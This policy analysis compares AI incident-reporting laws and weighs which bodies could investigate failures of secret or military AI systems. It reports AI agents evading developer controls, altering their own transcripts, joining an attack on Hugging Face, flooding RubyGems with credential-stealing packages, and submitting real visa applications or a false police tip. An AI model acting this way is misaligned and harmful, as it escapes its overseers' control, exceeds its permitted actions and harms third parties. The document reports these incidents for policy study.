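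The redactions soon led Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, to ask Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity may justify withholding material from publication but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence.

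Byrne's argument is strong because White's reason was about what other AI developers might learn. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it could let a few members or advisers read the report in its London office. Anthropic had explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gives evaluators deep access because some information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. The same reasoning could apply to a small group from Parliament.

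Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, doubts that private access is enough. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. The science is young, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. In the maintenance case, one true sentence can replace a secret table because investigators know what each answer would mean, but when experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence, one expert's sentence cannot replace it.

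## Do incident laws reach secret systems, and which body could investigate them?

Anthropic agreed to show METR its private evidence but refused to show it to Byrne's committee. Incident-reporting laws passed by California, New York, Illinois and the EU take some of these decisions away from companies, but they mainly require developers of powerful models to tell a government office that something went wrong. They don't cover most secret systems, and none of them requires an outside investigation.

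### What developers must report

In March 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no significant attempt in the United States to legislate on AI incident reporting. Eighteen months later California enacted SB 53, which applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident".

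Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require serious harm. A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, only if it causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one of a few causes, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

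The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for developers of the most capable models. The EU column includes the voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
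| What to report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined in much the same way | Serious incidents |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the code sets at two to 15 days |
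| Evidence to keep | Full text of redacted safety documents, for five years | Full text of redacted safety documents | Under the code, documentation of the incident, for five years |
| Federal or military use | Lawful federal activity is not a catastrophic risk, and federal contracts can override the law | Same definition of catastrophic risk | No rules for systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

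New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's and starts earlier. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a company must report in New York once it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, but in California only once one definitely has. A company could delay reporting in California by continuing to investigate whether the event qualified.

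Both states require a report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. If the maintenance case qualified, "The agent released an engine part that was over its limit" would meet the last requirement, but it would not help anyone tell whether the cause was an old table or a mistaken profile. California exempts the reports from public records requests. From January 2027, its emergency office must produce an annual summary with anonymised totals.

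Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports. Akerman, a law firm, compares it loosely with securities law, because it makes developers disclose their safety plans and leaves others to judge them. But Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). An auditor could find poor logging before an incident occurs. A yearly audit is less useful for explaining a particular failure, because many logs expire within weeks.

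### A rule on redaction that stops at published documents

SB 53 has the clearest redaction rule of these laws. A developer may cut text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each cut as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original text for five years. New York has a similar rule, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

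SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only what a developer has to publish, which is its general safety framework, including any text it later removes, and a short report on each new model. The rule doesn't cover activity logs or incident reports, which go to the state in confidence, so SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from deleting the log of an incident the day after reporting it. LaRoche calls this kind of omission a forensic gap. State laws require developers to report incidents, but they don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep.

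The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so each fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of the developer's annual revenue. New York's attorney general enforces that state's law, and victims can't sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance.

### Federal work under the state laws

Suppose a frontier model on a classified network helps select a target, and the strike kills 60 people. If the strike was lawful, the risk does not count as catastrophic under SB 53, because the definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The developer might still have to report if it had lost control of the model, since that category has no federal exception. However, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a contract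 that forbade the developer to disclose anything about the deployment would probably block the report.

A developer also has to know about an incident before it can report it. Anthropic has told a court that it can't see how the Pentagon uses its models, so its 15-day reporting period might never begin. The Pentagon and its contractors would know, but SB 53 doesn't require operators to report incidents. In the maintenance case, the contractor doesn't have to report to California because it did not train the model. The developer wouldn't have to report either, because nobody was hurt and misreading a table is unlikely to count as a loss of control.

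Federal reporting could also replace state reporting. California's emergency office may designate a federal law or guidance document as an alternative if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose this alternative would no longer have to report to California, but would break California law if it failed to meet the federal standard, so even voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes a comparable power in New York. State officials might learn of fewer incidents under these arrangements, which is a drawback for investigators.

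### Europe's defence exclusion and its cleared inspectors

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. If an army and a supermarket chain both screen recruits with the same software, its developer must still comply with the Act, because the software's use isn't exclusively military. The exclusion refers only to systems, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties for that model even if an excluded system uses it. It is much less clear whether the developer would have to report a failure inside an army's classified system, because national security remains each country's responsibility.

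For high-risk systems such as recruitment software, Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days, and to investigate them. The developer must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This is the closest any of these laws comes to preserving evidence after an incident. A similar rule for models might have given regulators a chance to object before OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face case. Article 73 has little effect yet because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties.

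Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and classified information. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises, but inspectors can demand immediate access to it or a copy. Only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it. The police therefore can't refuse a cleared inspector on the grounds that the documents are secret. Article 78 covers documentation of how a system works, though, and an investigator would also need the log of what it did.

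### The Hugging Face attack under both sets of rules

California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to Zaheed Kara's GovAI policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody died, no weights were stolen, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth category is more arguable. Agents altered some of their own transcripts and got around OpenAI's controls, and ExploitGym was not designed to provoke deception of the developer, so the answer depends on whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents joining an unauthorised attack is fair evidence that it did, but under the law, the company that would have to report the incident makes the first judgement. The main model may also fall outside SB 53, however dangerous it is, because the law covers only models trained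 with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, notes that public information doesn't establish whether OpenAI used that many.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains why it may not have had to. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure in EU law, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission interprets the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches. Its guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, both contain this interpretation, but neither binds a court.

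The Act also covers mainly models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the incident. LawAI argues that the incident probably still fell within the rules because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A report would then have had to describe the unreleased model too. On this reasoning, an attack by unreleased models alone might have gone unreported.

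In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded the software repository RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident, though it reported a different attack under the same rules, which suggests that what it reports depends heavily on its own reading of the law. It hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

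GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an outside inquiry after an incident is reported, or require developers to share what they learn across the industry. The code asks for a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and the inputs behind them, which is far more than the plain statement California requires, but the developer writes it. The Commission can demand documents and appoint independent experts to test a model. It gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack, and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong when applied to a company, but would be of little use for a classified system in the United States.

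### The White House calls disclosure an obligation

The federal government's position changed quickly after a test at Anthropic went wrong. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic notified the department on 8 October.

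The next day the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. The statement presented this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A task force's statement can't create a legal duty without a law, regulation or contract behind it.

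So far the government has mostly worked without these. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules. The task force has until about the middle of February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. A day after the meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices for AI incidents, which define an incident much more widely than California does. An action the AI takes without instruction can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance separately covers near-misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. The visa applications would probably count as a control incident, although they fall far below California's threshold.

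The task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design the system through which companies will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Pentagon can protect classified details and may already know about incidents on its own networks. But it is a major customer of these companies, and it has excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, so Anthropic might reasonably worry about how the Pentagon would use a candid account of its failures. And if an AI system run by the Pentagon fails, the report will go to an official in the same department.

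The outside auditors come from a separate arrangement, an accord that AI chief executives signed with President Trump in September and that Trump has called "morally binding". On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before the standards exist. Because the companies hire them, the auditors will need contracts that let them see incident logs and tell someone outside the company if access is refused.

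### Candid reports and lawsuits

A useful incident report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use the same information against the company. Even the dates can be damaging, as Anthropic's disclosures show. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticised the delay of about two months. California's 15-day reporting period starts at discovery, so a developer that looks less carefully for incidents gets more time. Even if this incident had qualified, the period would not have begun until late September.

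Prosecutors may already be able to charge a company whose AI agents break into other people's computers. In a separate article, LawAI finds a plausible argument for this under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, but the argument raises hard questions about intent and a company's responsibility for its agents. LawAI wants Congress to extend the law to developers and operators who recklessly cause such a break-in. This change would punish carelessness, but it would also make companies warier of describing it.

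GovAI and LawAI suggest a safe harbour, which protects companies from some penalties if they report. Aviation has used one for half a century. NASA, which can't punish pilots, collects confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA normally waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, also treats whether reports go to a regulator as an important choice.

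A safe harbour should protect a company's written analysis but leave the log available to courts, much as the Air Force protects a safety board's opinions but not the flight data. If a developer could make a log useless in court by attaching it to a report, people harmed by its agent would lose their best evidence.

### Four proposals for closing the gap

GovAI's seven recommendations come closest to a complete answer to the forensic gap. It wants developers to report near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Governments would specify what data developers must preserve, require independent investigations of the most serious events, and check that developers carry out their repairs. GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to attribute actions to particular agents, for early reporting under safe harbours, and for sharing lessons across the industry.

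One objection is that near-miss reports could overwhelm a small office. Agents constantly attempt forbidden actions, so a rule that counted every blocked attempt would produce a huge number of reports about safeguards that worked. Regulators would have to accept summaries of the routine ones. A more important objection for secret systems is that rules about which records developers must preserve won't protect the maintenance log, because the contractor holds it.

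LawAI's proposal for California is narrower. It is also more immediate, because the state's Executive Order N-9-26 has already asked officials to recommend changes to SB 53. The proposal would make an autonomous cyberattack reportable even if nobody is hurt, and would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of the computing power used to train them. California's emergency office could demand records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish findings, and developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. These rules would have given the state real power over OpenAI in July. But a state can't compel the Pentagon to hand over records or authorise a contractor to disclose classified ones, so California still couldn't investigate a classified failure.

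*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system based on those used in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. Before releasing an advanced AI system, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if the developer had claimed that a model can't help an amateur find software flaws, and an amateur then used it to find one, the developer would have to notify a federal agency within 24 hours. The agency could obtain access to the model and relevant documents to find the cause, then require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

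This definition covers problems that have not yet hurt anyone, which California's mostly does not. But a developer could write a vague case that few events would contradict, so the agency would have to review each case in advance. Ortega's regime covers only publicly released systems, so it would have excluded the main model in the Hugging Face attack and might exclude a version built only for the military. Ortega notes, however, that developers could also write such cases for internal use.

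The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wants Congress to investigate. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) argues that the government must evaluate systemic failures to inform meaningful regulation. Congress can question both agencies and companies, and it can change the law afterwards. The objection is that members may use an inquiry to attack a company or an administration, and few could interpret an agent's log without help.

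Some critics doubt that these failures need a new kind of investigator. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent test failures on badly built test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented. That probably explains how some agents got out of them, but not why hundreds of those agents then joined an attack. Thallam also thinks Congress could plausibly set up incident reporting.

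### Five candidates for investigating a secret system

The table assumes that an AI system has failed inside the Pentagon or at one of its contractors.

| Candidate | Legal power | Access to secrets | Independence | Ability to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's inspector general | Can subpoena records and witnesses | Broad, with cleared staff | Sits inside the department, and the president can remove the holder | Publishes reports without classified parts |
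| CAISSI, the federal AI centre | No general power to compel | Depends on agreements and clearances | Part of the Commerce Department, with informal ties to the White House | Can publish, subject to those agreements |
| Congressional committee | Can subpoena records and witnesses | Members need no clearance, but staff do | Independent of the executive, but partisan | Can publish, though secret material usually needs executive review |
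| New board like the NTSB | Whatever Congress gives it | Needs a right in law and cleared staff | Could be strong, if members are hard to dismiss | Could have a duty to publish |
| Private evaluator such as METR | None | Only by permission | Outside government, but depends on invitations | Whatever the contract allows |

The inspector general is the only candidate that already has both cleared staff and the power to compel a contractor to hand over records. In the maintenance case, that office could subpoena the document store's change history and the developer's records on the model, and read the flight record. Its main weakness is that the defence secretary can legally stop an investigation to protect certain secrets, such as operational plans, although Congress must then be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal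 judge later ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but didn't reinstate anyone. An inspector general would also have to borrow people who understand language models.

CAISI has those people. It is part of NIST and helped write the October guidance, but NIST is not a regulator and relies mostly on companies' cooperation. The Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. This doesn't show that anyone has altered a finding, but an investigator of a government system must be able to give the White House unwelcome findings, and outsiders can't easily monitor an informal reporting line.

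Congress could strengthen CAISI by passing a law like the one that has let its parent, NIST, investigate deadly building collapses since 2002. NIST's powers under that law are modelled on the NTSB's and include subpoenas. A similar law for AI would let CAISI compel evidence, but it would need separate provisions to protect the centre's staff from pressure by the executive.

A congressional committee, by contrast, doesn't answer to the White House, and the Senate's study of the CIA shows that it can publish findings an agency objects to, though this may take years. Its power to investigate depends largely on which party controls it, because members of the minority party usually can't issue subpoenas. Rapallo (2026), in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, notes that people seldom specify which oversight tools the minority does have. In August 2026, 29 House Democrats, who couldn't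 compel an answer, wrote to OpenAI to ask how it monitors its agents during tests and called for hearings, according to Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*.

Witnesses at a hearing can explain the problem in an afternoon, but a hearing produces less evidence than a full study. Reconstructing what an agent did takes staff, computers and access to its logs. The Senate hearing on 30 September, where METR's president testified, also covered developers' liability, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

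A new board would be the best of the five options for routine investigations, provided Congress wrote the law well. The law would need to give it a right to classified logs that no agency could evade by redefining the inquiry, as the Energy Department did with its safety board. People would also need to trust the board's purpose. Federal law bars courts from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in damages suits, and the same rule would make developers' staff more willing to speak frankly to an AI board. Fixed terms would help protect the board's independence but can't guarantee it. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and the Cyber Safety Review Board lost all its members that year.

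An AI board would have a harder job than the NTSB in one respect, because the NTSB has no authority over most military accidents. Congress would have to decide whether the AI board could investigate a military system over the Pentagon's objection. If it couldn't, it would be a civilian board with no role in the maintenance case. A reasonable compromise would let the military lead the investigation but give the board's cleared staff the right to read the log and publish a dissent.

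Private evaluators can't fill this role alone because they have no right to enter a contractor's building. But METR has more experience reading agents' transcripts than most public bodies, and a board or an inspector general could hire its cleared staff for a single case. The staff would then work under the public body's subpoena, so the contractor couldn't choose their questions or end their visit.
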